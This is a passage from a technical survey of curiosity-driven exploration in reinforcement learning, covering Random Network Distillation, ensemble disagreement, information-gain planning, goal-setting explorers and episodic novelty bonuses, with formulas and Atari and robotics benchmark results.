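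With the wrong architecture, though, the predictor can learn to match the target network even on new scenes. *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* describes an experiment in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its immediate neighbours. Both networks processed the grid in three-by-three patches. The predictor learned a rule that worked for every patch, so new scenes no longer earned a larger reward than old ones.

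### The link to counts

The RND bonus only loosely resembles a bonus based on visit counts. If every state had its own weights and each visit halved the predictor's remaining error, the squared error would be 1, 1/4 and 1/16 over the first three visits, while a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be 1, 0.71 and 0.58. By the eleventh visit, the RND bonus would be about one millionth and the count bonus would still be 0.30. A smaller learning rate would slow the RND bonus's decay, but the decay would still be exponential.

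Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call the practical result bonus inconsistency. Late in training, RND barely distinguishes states the agent has visited often from those it has visited less. The bonuses are also inconsistent early in training, when some unvisited states earn more than others purely because of the random weights.

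Their remedy uses several fixed random targets. At each visit, the method picks one of them at random and trains the predictor towards its output. The best the predictor can do is output the average of the answers it has received for that observation. Let $\mu$ be the mean output of all the targets for that observation and $B_2$ the mean of their squared outputs. Then the quantity

$$y = \frac{\hat f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}$$

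has an expected value of $1/n$ after $n$ visits. If there are two targets, one always giving +1 and the other −1, then $\mu = 0$, $B_2 = 1$ and $y$ is the squared average of $n$ coin flips. That is Lobel and colleagues' coin-flip counter from the section on counting, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a special case of their method.

The estimate is unreliable when $n$ is small, so the bonus combines $\sqrt{y}$ with the predictor's squared distance from $\mu$. In a test on data with a known distribution, this bonus was closer to the ideal $1/\sqrt{n}$ pattern than RND's, with a divergence of 0.048 against 0.095. The uncertainty on each figure was about 0.04, so the result is only suggestive. The method also scored higher than RND on Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the set of targets with random draws from a normal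 distribution for each state. Its analysis assumes that these distributions are independent across states, which the paper notes may not hold for similar states.

### The link to ensembles

Networks in an ensemble, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, tend to make similar predictions where they have data and different ones elsewhere. Burda and colleagues noticed that each output of the RND networks could be treated as one ensemble member, with the RND error as an estimate of the variance across the members' predictions.

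In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if infinitely wide RND networks have $K$ outputs, half their average squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance among $K+1$ separately trained networks. They also construct a special target that turns the errors into samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of predictions that remain plausible given the data. In a small experiment with two-layer networks and ten training points, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variance shrank as the networks got wider.

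In this infinite limit, the variance depends on the inputs the networks trained on but not on the answers they learned. The equivalence therefore supports using RND to measure where the agent lacks data, but not how hard something is to learn. The proof also requires a fixed dataset and training to convergence, whereas an exploring agent's data keep changing. Zanger and colleagues leave that case open, along with networks of ordinary width that learn their own features.

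Other recent work looks at how novelty the agent could reach later affects its choice now. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets RND as a simple form of optimism, in which one network measures novelty and another estimates how much novelty lies ahead. In its experiments, reliable exploration depended on using many random targets and on keeping the networks able to learn as the bonuses changed. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random value functions as the targets, so the error for an action includes errors at the states it leads to. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) still uses plain RND, applying it to a language model's internal features during training on maths problems.

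### Normalisation and two value estimates

Because the target network is frozen, it can't adjust its weights to the scale of its inputs, and its outputs may hardly vary if the images are badly scaled. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from each pixel, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They run a random agent briefly before training to get initial values for these statistics. They also divide the intrinsic reward by the running standard deviation of the intrinsic returns (the summed future rewards), because the size of the error varies greatly between games and during training.

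*How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* shows how implementation details can undermine the method. In one test, the target's initial weights were so small that its output was always about 0.5, so the predictor only had to learn that constant. In another, a bug gave the agent a new target in every episode, so the reward jumped back up each time. According to OpenAI, small details determined whether an agent never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge or could finish the first level.

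Anyone using RND must also decide whether future rewards still count after the game ends. Suppose an agent is considering a dangerous jump that might lead to a secret room. If curiosity rewards after "game over" don't count, a failed jump loses everything the agent might have discovered later, so it becomes too cautious. In practice, it loses only the time needed to play back to the same spot. Burda and colleagues therefore count curiosity rewards across games. They don't do this for the score, because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat this forever.

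The agent's network has two value heads, which are separate outputs for the expected future game reward and curiosity reward. The agent adds them to get the total value, $V = V_E + V_I$. Separate heads also allow a different discount factor for each reward. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value, and with 0.999 it keeps 61%. Raising the factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999 improved results greatly, but raising it for curiosity as well made them worse.

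The evidence for the two heads is mixed. Letting the curiosity reward continue across games helped the agent find more rooms, but its average score stayed about the same. When both kinds of reward stopped at the end of a game, adding the second head did not improve results.

### Atari results in 2018

Burda and colleagues combined RND with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone and with PPO plus a bonus based on a forward model's prediction error. All the agents trained with sticky actions. The table gives average final scores.

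| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND became famous for its results on Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had beaten the average human at the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel, RND averaged 10,070 points. In one longer, smaller-scale run, the agent visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and scored 17,500.

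The gains were uneven, however. RND found no positive reward in Pitfall! and didn't help in Solaris. On Gravitar, it didn't consistently beat the agent without a bonus. RND also used 1.97 billion frames in the standard setting, which is about a year of continuous play and roughly 20 times as much data as Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent had used to set its record. Averages for Montezuma's Revenge are unstable because a run's result can depend on whether the agent first learns to leave the starting room by the left or the right.

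The random target may not be essential. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current image, with everything else unchanged. It did worse than RND but better than no bonus. Like RND's prediction task, reconstruction has a fixed answer because the current image determines the target.

### Is RND immune to noise?

OpenAI's blog post says that RND is "immune to the noisy-TV problem". That is true when the randomness is only in which familiar image appears next. If a television shows 100 still pictures in random order, the predictor will eventually learn the target's output for all of them. Sticky actions trapped the agent with the forward-model bonus between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, but they didn't trap the RND agent, because both rooms soon became familiar to its predictor.

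Static is different because its images don't repeat. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. The target's output for each pattern is fixed, but the predictor has never trained on the pattern now on the screen, so RND treats it like a new room.

The bonus for watching static would fade if the predictor generalised from the static it has seen to new static, which it might. In the example with two numbers, it would learn the target's output for every possible observation almost at once. But then its error would also be low in a new room, so the agent would get no bonus for finding one. RND needs a predictor that generalises across noise but not across places, and its training does nothing to encourage this.

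The experiments fit this explanation. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an RND agent that saw the random patterns hardly ever left the noisy half, while one that saw only its own position didn't get stuck. In *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), RND almost never succeeded on three grid-world tasks when the agent's own actions triggered noise, though it kept most of its coverage on a button puzzle.

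The theorem about ensembles doesn't support the claim, because it compares networks that receive the same inputs. RND receives the observation that results from an action, including any noise, whereas an ensemble of world models receives the situation and the action and predicts the result.

### The same bonuses under one protocol

The 2018 table can't show how much of the progress on Atari came from better bonuses, because earlier papers used other learning algorithms and different amounts of data. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then trained the agent with sticky actions for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. They also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding learned noise to the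 network's weights instead of using a bonus.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
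| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| Yars' Revenge | 44,143 | 56,794 | 43,173 | 45,821 | 52,570 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly helped, but RND was hardly better than the pseudo-counts of 2016. In the other games with sparse rewards, ε-greedy exploration did about as well as any bonus, and on Gravitar it did better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly the same amount. For example, of the two games in the last two rows, Chopper Command and Yars' Revenge, RND raised the score on one and lowered it on the other. NoisyNets gave the most consistent improvements.

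On Venture, the agent in the RND paper scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with one. Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus, exploring only through occasional random actions. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory already provides some of the benefit of a bonus because it replays some past transitions more often than others. A rare but important event can then have a large effect on learning even if the agent has no extra incentive to repeat it. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), DreamerV2, an agent that learns inside its own world model, likewise needed no exploration bonus to match Rainbow with ICM on Montezuma's Revenge.

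Neither the choice of tuning games nor the length of training explained the poor results. Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and pseudo-counts on five other games, most of them easy to explore, but still found little benefit outside a few games. They also trained for a billion frames on some games. Among the hard games, the longer training helped only RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

The comparison is less fair to the complete RND system. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they used only the RND bonus, without other techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to its final performance. Guo and colleagues tested RND with a different learner on ten hard games, where it did better on average than no bonus. RND can therefore help in games other than Montezuma's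 Revenge, but its success in that game is poor evidence that it will help in others.

### Saved keys and lost frontiers

Burda and colleagues say that RND handles local exploration, such as finding out what happens if the agent touches an object or avoids it, but can't handle plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time. For example, the first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them and walk past easier doors that offer an immediate reward. The novelty bonus for saving keys is too small to outweigh those rewards, so RND agents only rarely find this strategy.

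Ecoffet, Lehman and colleagues (2018) propose a more general diagnosis, which they call detachment, in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Imagine an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and finds enough novelty there to explore all of it. The other half of the west maze is still novel, but the path to it is familiar and no longer earns a bonus. The agent may also have forgotten how to get there. Exploration therefore stalls with half of the west maze unexplored.

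Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an explicit archive of places to return to. It treats game images that look the same after heavy shrinking as one "cell", and stores a way of reaching each cell. Then it repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, perhaps favouring newer ones.
2. Return to it by reloading the saved state of the game.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one is better.

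This phase uses no neural network and no novelty bonus. It found 37 rooms on average in Montezuma's Revenge and solved the first level in 65% of runs. The routes it finds work only if the game behaves identically every time, so a second phase trains a neural network to imitate them under random disturbances. With sticky actions during both training and testing, the networks averaged 33,836 points.

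The researchers could also define cells by the agent's position, room, level and number of keys. The same spot then counts as a separate place to explore from when the agent holds two keys, which matters for the problem of saving keys. With these cells, the average score rose to 281,264. On Pitfall!, Go-Explore averaged 20,527 with cells based on position and room number. With cells based only on shrunken images, it found no reward, probably because many of the game's rooms look identical.

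These scores show that returning to remembered places is extremely effective, even when the exploration afterwards is random. They are weaker evidence that detachment held RND back, because reloading a saved game also lets the agent skip every trap on the way. The RND agent had to survive the journey each time, with sticky actions throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that RND still held the record for that version of Montezuma's Revenge in December 2018. For environments that can't be reset, they proposed training a policy to travel back to a chosen cell, which they were still testing.

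## How can an agent plan towards what it does not know?

An RND agent finds out how novel a room is only by entering it. The reward then makes the room more attractive, even though the next visit will be less novel. The agent may go back many times before it unlearns this attraction. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls this kind of exploration reactive and the wasted visits over-commitment. In active exploration, the agent estimates how much it would learn in places it hasn't visited and plans a route to them.

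An agent can't directly use prediction error to plan towards what it does not know, because calculating the error requires the next observation, which the agent gets only after acting. Schmidhuber's first curious system had an extra output that forecast the error, but such a forecast is based on past errors and may be badly wrong in new situations. To plan, the agent needs a reward that it can calculate from a situation and an action alone.

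### Disagreement among models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, get such a reward by training several world models instead of one. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance among their $K$ predictions:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar f\,\big)^2$$

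where $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict that a push will move a ball to position 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average is 3 and their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The agent tries the push several times, the ball always stops at 3, and after training the models predict 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1. The variance is now 0.005, so the agent has almost no reason to push the ball again.

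As the models see more flips of a fair coin, their predictions all approach 0.5, so their disagreement vanishes but their error doesn't. If each model averages its own random sample of $n$ past flips, the variance among their predictions is about $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 flips. As shown in the section on noise, the expected error for this coin is $0.25 + 0.25/n$. Disagreement estimates only the second term, which more data removes.

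The reward has to be the variance of the models' predictions, not of their errors. If the right answer is 3 and two models predict 2 and 4, both have an error of 1, so the errors don't vary even though the predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding the variance of the errors, and it did much worse.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, while prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. In the maze with a TV and a remote control, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Without the TV, the two did about equally well.

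Because the reward doesn't depend on an unknown outcome, the agent can also calculate how a small change in its action would change the disagreement, and use this to adjust its policy. With this method, a real robot arm learned to touch objects in fewer than 1,000 tries. On objects it hadn't seen before, 67% of its actions made contact, against 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm that learned from prediction error by ordinary reinforcement learning. The two trained arms differed in both reward and learning method, so the gap between them may come from either or both. In simulation, where only the learning method changed, the direct calculation was about ten times faster.

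### From information gain to variance

Disagreement is a rough stand-in for information gain. Let $w$ be the parameters of the world model and $p(w)$ the agent's belief about them. Before acting, the agent can average over the outcomes it thinks possible and ask how far its belief would move:

$$IG(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s',\,w}\left[\ln\frac{p(w \mid s,a,s')}{p(w)}\right]$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals $p(s' \mid s,a,w)\,/\,p(s' \mid s,a)$, since choosing an action tells the agent nothing by itself. Splitting the logarithm then gives

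$$IG(s,a) = H\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(s' \mid s,a,w)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew the right model, which is the expected noise.

Suppose the agent considers two models of a coin equally likely. If one predicts heads for certain and the other tails for certain, the total entropy is 1 bit and the noise entropy is 0, so a flip is worth 1 bit, enough to settle which model is right. If both models predict a fair coin, the total and noise entropies are both 1 bit, so a flip is worth nothing.

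Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, get from this formula to the variance in three steps:

1. A handful of equally weighted models represents the whole belief $p(w)$.
2. Every model predicts a Gaussian outcome with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The noise term is then a constant, so only the total entropy matters.
3. The entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no convenient formula, so the variance among the models' average predictions replaces it. Both tend to grow as the predictions move apart.

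The last step substitutes variance for information gain without proving them equivalent, and the two can differ greatly. With five models, an observation can at most reveal which one is right, a gain of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. If there is little noise, the predictions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 already come very close to this limit. Predictions of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a hundred times the variance, but the agent would learn hardly anything more from an observation.

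The fixed noise level matters too. If the agent's belief about the average outcome is Gaussian with variance $V$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the information gain is $\tfrac12\ln(1+V/\sigma^2)$. Suppose $V = 0.005$ in two places, but the noise variance is 0.0001 in one and 1 in the other. The information gain is 1.97 in the first and only 0.0025 in the second, yet an agent rewarded only for $V$ would value them equally.

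### Three ways to use information gain

Shyam and colleagues trace the use of information gain as a reward to 1995. They credit Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber's *Planning to Be Surprised* (2011) with proving that expected information gains add up over a sequence of observations. An agent can therefore sum future gains as it would future rewards, and plan to maximise the total. Sun and colleagues did this with dynamic programming, but only in worlds small enough to describe in a table.

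*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) made information gain practical for simulated robots. Its world model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. After each transition, the agent computes how the new observation would change these numbers, and its reward is the distance between the old and new beliefs. For example, a weight whose mean moves from 0 to 1 while its standard deviation stays at 1 adds 0.5 to the reward.

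On three control tasks with sparse rewards, agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. Agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly, while VIME usually succeeded. But VIME depends on a good estimate of the agent's belief about the model's weights, and it treats all the weights as independent. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that a better approximation made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

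*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes VIME and ensemble variance as approximations of the same quantity, the change in the agent's beliefs. Unlike ensemble variance, VIME computes its reward after the transition, so it is still reactive.

Shyam and colleagues' method, MAX, plans with an ensemble of models. The agent practises in a simulation that uses a randomly chosen model from the ensemble at each step, and its reward is the total entropy minus the average noise entropy. For continuous states, MAX uses a different kind of entropy, which has a formula for mixtures of Gaussians. In principle, this accounts for noise that varies from place to place. In the continuous experiments, however, a setting shrank those differences to a tenth of their size, which brings MAX close to the fixed-noise assumption.

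The first test was a chain of 50 states where the left and right actions were swapped in about half of them. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive agents had tried about 40% of them after 60 episodes. Those agents were also trying to earn the task's reward, so they weren't built for pure exploration.

A fairer comparison used a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, while an agent that had the same reward but did not plan in simulation got only about halfway.

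The gains add up only if the agent updates its beliefs along the planned route. MAX keeps them fixed while it plans, so it values a second pass through an uncertain transition as much as the first. In the chain, this led it to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

### Plan2Explore

Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, plans from camera images. It repeats the following steps:

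1. An encoder turns each image of 64 by 64 pixels into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A recurrent world model combines the embedding with the previous latent state and action to get the current latent state. It also learns to predict the next latent state before the image arrives.
3. Five small networks each predict the next image's embedding from the latent state and the action. The variance among their predictions is the reward.
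4. The world model generates imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states produced without acting in the environment. The exploration policy trains on these to maximise the total disagreement, with a value network estimating the disagreement beyond the end of each rollout.
5. The agent follows this policy in the real environment, stores what it observes and trains all the networks again.

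The agent can imagine thousands of futures in parallel because it doesn't need to generate images during a rollout. A single world model predicts the result of each imagined action, and the five small networks only supply the reward.

To test the value of planning, the researchers built a version called retrospective disagreement. It used a one-step planner, which couldn't aim for states more than one step beyond the agent's stored experience. Each agent explored for a million steps without a task, then had 150,000 steps to learn one. The table gives scores out of 1,000 for three of the eight tasks and the average over all eight.

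| Exploration method | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Reacher Easy | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 698 | 893 | 849 | 644 |
| Planned prediction error | 573 | 932 | 894 | 538 |
| Retrospective disagreement | 80 | 821 | 104 | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | 1 | 29 | 612 | 210 |
| Random actions | 19 | 309 | 359 | 155 |

Removing long-range planning lowered scores by 385 points on average, while replacing disagreement with prediction error lowered them by only 106. These simulations contain little randomness, so they didn't test disagreement's main advantage. In Reacher Easy, the retrospective agent did worse than random exploration, which suggests that the one-step planner had problems beyond a lack of foresight. MAX's low scores also show that planning isn't enough on its own. Each result comes from only three runs.

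### Where disagreement goes wrong

Models can all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose all five models were trained only on unlocked doors and predict that a locked door will open. The variance of their predictions is zero, so the agent has no reason to try the door. Different starting weights and training samples make such shared mistakes less likely, but don't rule them out.

Using more models helps, but it takes more computing power. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX beat a rival method when it had 16 or more models, but fell well behind as the ensemble shrank. The paper notes that a large vision model can fill a whole graphics processor, so an ensemble might need one processor per model. Plan2Explore limits the computation by having its five small networks share an encoder and latent state, but these networks can't disagree about anything the encoder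 leaves out.

A policy that trains in imagination can also exploit errors in the world model. If the model wrongly lets a robot arm pass through a table, the policy may plan to move through it to reach states where the models disagree. Shyam and colleagues argue that exploration partly corrects such errors, because the models disagree about parts of the world that are hard to learn, and the agent then collects more data there. This works less well when all the models share the error. Small errors also build up over long plans. Even after MAX had explored the ant's maze, its models weren't good enough to plan a task there.

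Heavy noise makes disagreement fade slowly. The variance among the models is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of visits. With a noise variance of 100, it takes about 40 visits to fall to 2.5, the initial disagreement about the ball, 100 visits to fall to 1, and 20,000 to fall to 0.005. MAX explored the chain more slowly when Shyam and colleagues made the state at one end random. A noisy action also reduced an ensemble agent's coverage in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test.

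### Exploration with a guarantee

To plan a route towards what it does not know, an agent needs to know where each action leads. Many methods use the model's average prediction, but if that is wrong, the planner may overlook places the agent could reach. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by applying optimism, the principle behind R-MAX, to what the agent could learn. Its method, OPAX, looks for the route with the largest sum of $\tfrac12\ln(1+V/\sigma^2)$, where $V$ is the model's uncertainty.

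OPAX lets the planner choose any outcome that the model considers plausible:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\,\eta_t, \qquad -1 \le \eta_t \le 1$$

Here $\mu$ is the average prediction, $u$ is the standard deviation of the model's uncertainty and $\beta$ sets the width of the plausible range. (The full version also adds the environment's noise.) The planner chooses $\eta_t$ as if it were part of the action. If $\mu = 2$ and $\beta u = 1$, it may assume any landing point for the robot between 1 and 3. Suppose an unexplored region begins at 2.8. A planner that uses the average would treat the region as out of reach, but OPAX tries to get there. If the attempt fails, the agent still learns more about where that action leads.

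Gaussian processes are statistical models that give an uncertainty with every prediction. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for these models, the uncertainty falls to zero as episodes accumulate, everywhere the agent can reach within an episode. The bound on the remaining variance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes at least four times as many episodes.

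The proof requires sufficiently smooth dynamics and well-calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with high probability the true outcome lies within the plausible range everywhere. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the bound can grow exponentially with episode length. The result for neural networks is only conditional, because nobody has a general bound on how quickly such models become certain.

In the experiments, optimism made less difference than the theory might suggest. On a simulated pendulum, all the methods that planned for uncertainty did well with Gaussian processes, and OPAX was slightly ahead with neural-network ensembles. On a task with a robot arm and four blocks, where the state has 58 numbers, OPAX did about as well as the best alternatives.

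### Explorers that set themselves goals

An agent that always seeks new states may never learn to return to the ones it has found. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with LEXA, which trains two policies inside one world model. The explorer seeks states where predictions disagree, as in Plan2Explore. The achiever practises reaching images drawn from the agent's past experience. A user can later give the achiever an image of a goal, and it tries to reach that goal without further training.

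The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to its goal. One option is to compare the latent states of the current and goal images. This works for body poses, but in a kitchen the agent can score well by matching the position of its arm and ignoring the kettle. The other option is to estimate how many steps separate the two images. The arm can move into place in a few steps, so this measure puts more weight on objects such as the kettle. The table gives the percentage of goal images reached.

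| Method | Kitchen | Two blocks and bins | Four-legged robot poses | Two-legged robot poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, distance in steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, similarity of latent states | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| Dynamic Distance Learning | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |

The method in the last row also measures distance in steps, but has no separate explorer. Good exploration wasn't enough on its own either. When Mendonca and colleagues combined LEXA's explorer with two other goal-learning methods, neither reached more than 16% of the goals in any environment.

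LEXA picks its practice goals at random. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, choose them for what the agent would discover on the way. The obvious choice is a rarely visited state, but a beginner told to go to an unexplored part of a maze may end up somewhere familiar, or in a dead end. Their method, PEG, instead selects the goal

$$g^* = \arg\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[V^E(s_T)\big]$$

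where $s_T$ is the state in which the achiever would actually end up if told to reach $g$, and $V^E$ is the total disagreement that the explorer could expect to collect from there. PEG estimates both in imagination. The agent then pursues the goal for the first half of the episode and explores for the second, much like Go-Explore but without reloading a saved game.

A goal can be useful even if it is impossible to reach. In an ant maze, PEG sometimes chose goals inside a wall, because trying to reach them took the ant somewhere worth exploring. Halfway through training, PEG had recorded about 68,000 visits to the furthest part of the maze, compared with about 3,000 for a method that chose the rarest states as goals. Without its exploration phase, PEG never reached the maze's test goals. A robot arm trained with PEG stacked three blocks in about 30% of attempts, while the alternatives stayed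 close to zero. Hu and colleagues warn that PEG's reliance on long imagined rollouts may be a weakness in longer tasks.

These experiments also returned the agent to its starting position after every episode. In *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024), a simulated ant started in the middle of an arena and had to learn to reach one corner, with no resets during training. PEG still did better than an earlier method designed for this setting, but the ant explored the whole arena evenly and spent much of its time in areas irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues' remedy sometimes sends the agent back to the starting position or to one of the task's goals before it explores. This improved results on the three hardest of eight tasks, but it requires knowing the goals in advance.

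## Should novelty be judged within one episode or over a lifetime?

Most of the bonuses discussed so far measure lifelong novelty, which is how new a state is relative to everything the agent has experienced. Episodic novelty is how new it is relative to what has happened since the current episode began. A kitchen that the agent has walked through in each of its last thousand episodes has almost no lifelong novelty, but it still has full episodic novelty when the agent first enters it in a new episode.

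### When every episode has a new map

Many simulators generate a new map for each episode. If the agent's observations show the map, every state is new, however long the agent trains. A lifelong bonus then stops being useful for directing exploration. RND's predictor, for instance, learns too slowly to change much within one episode, so the agent gets about the same bonus for returning to a corridor it has just left as for entering a new one.

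*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) introduced an extreme case, the Random Disco Maze. Each episode has a new maze, and every piece of wall changes colour at random at every step. Hitting a wall ends the episode. An RND agent learned to avoid the walls but not to explore, because moving back and forth between two squares gave it endless new images.

Counting only the agent's coordinates removes irrelevant detail, but visits on earlier maps then reduce the bonus for the same positions on a new map. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested this in MultiRoom, a grid game where the agent crosses several rooms with walls of lava. The lifelong bonus was $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the $N$th visit to a position. With a single map, the agent's average reward was 0.99. It fell to 0.59 with three maps, 0.23 with five,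 0.02 with ten and 0.00 when no map ever repeated. If the goal appeared in the top left corner, the agent might already have used up that corner's bonus on earlier maps. With an episodic bonus of 1 for the first visit to each position in an episode, the average stayed between 0.78 and 0.98.

### Crossing familiar ground

A lifelong bonus can also fade too early on a map that never changes. Suppose ten familiar rooms lie between the agent's starting point and a door it has never opened. After 10,000 visits to each room, a count bonus is only 0.01 per room, which adds up to 0.1 for the whole walk. If the agent can't yet make the walk reliably, it has little reason to practise, because it has never collected the reward behind the door either.

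An episodic bonus gives the agent a reward of 1 for each room it visits in an episode, so the same ten-room walk yields 10 every time. The agent therefore keeps crossing the familiar rooms and gets more chances to try the door. This solves part of the detachment problem described in the section on RND, without reloading saved games.

### Novelty as distance in steps

An episodic bonus for images needs a way to tell whether two images show the same place. Savinov and colleagues use the number of steps it takes to get from one to the other:

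1. The agent moves around and records what it sees. Images at most $k$ steps apart form "near" pairs, and images much further apart form "far" pairs.
2. A network learns to tell the two kinds apart. Its output is close to 1 for near pairs and close to 0 for far ones.
3. Each episode starts with an empty memory. At every step, the network compares the current image with each image in memory. The 90th percentile of its outputs is the similarity score $C$. (The maximum would be the obvious choice, but then one mistaken output could decide the score.)
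4. The agent's reward is $b = \alpha(\beta - C)$.
5. The image goes into memory only if the reward exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the previous image would always be in memory, one step away, and nothing would ever count as novel.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an image with $C = 0.1$ gives a reward of 0.4 and one with $C = 0.9$ gives a reward of $-0.4$. Savinov and colleagues prefer $\beta = 1$ when episodes can end early, because the reward is then never negative, and a negative reward could teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible.

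Changing a TV channel takes one step, so the agent should get almost no reward for the new picture, however unpredictable it is. The same applies to firing the gadget that trapped the ICM agent, described in the section on noise.

Savinov and colleagues tested agents on hundreds of unfamiliar mazes where each arrival at the goal was worth 10 points. When the start and goal were never in the same room, their agent averaged 40.5 points, compared with 11.2 for ICM and 8.6 with no bonus. An agent that received a bonus for each new patch of floor, calculated from its true position, averaged 54.3. Their agent's bonus also did not hurt performance in two tasks with frequent rewards.

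### Never Give Up

Badia and colleagues multiply an episodic term by a lifelong one:

$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{episodic}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\}$$

The episodic term is a soft count. The agent stores an encoding $f(x)$ of every observation in the current episode, using inverse-dynamics features like ICM's. It then finds the $k$ stored encodings $f_i$ closest to the current one and computes

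$$r_{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} K(f(x_t), f_i)} + 0.001}, \qquad K = \frac{0.001}{d^2/d_m^2 + 0.001}$$

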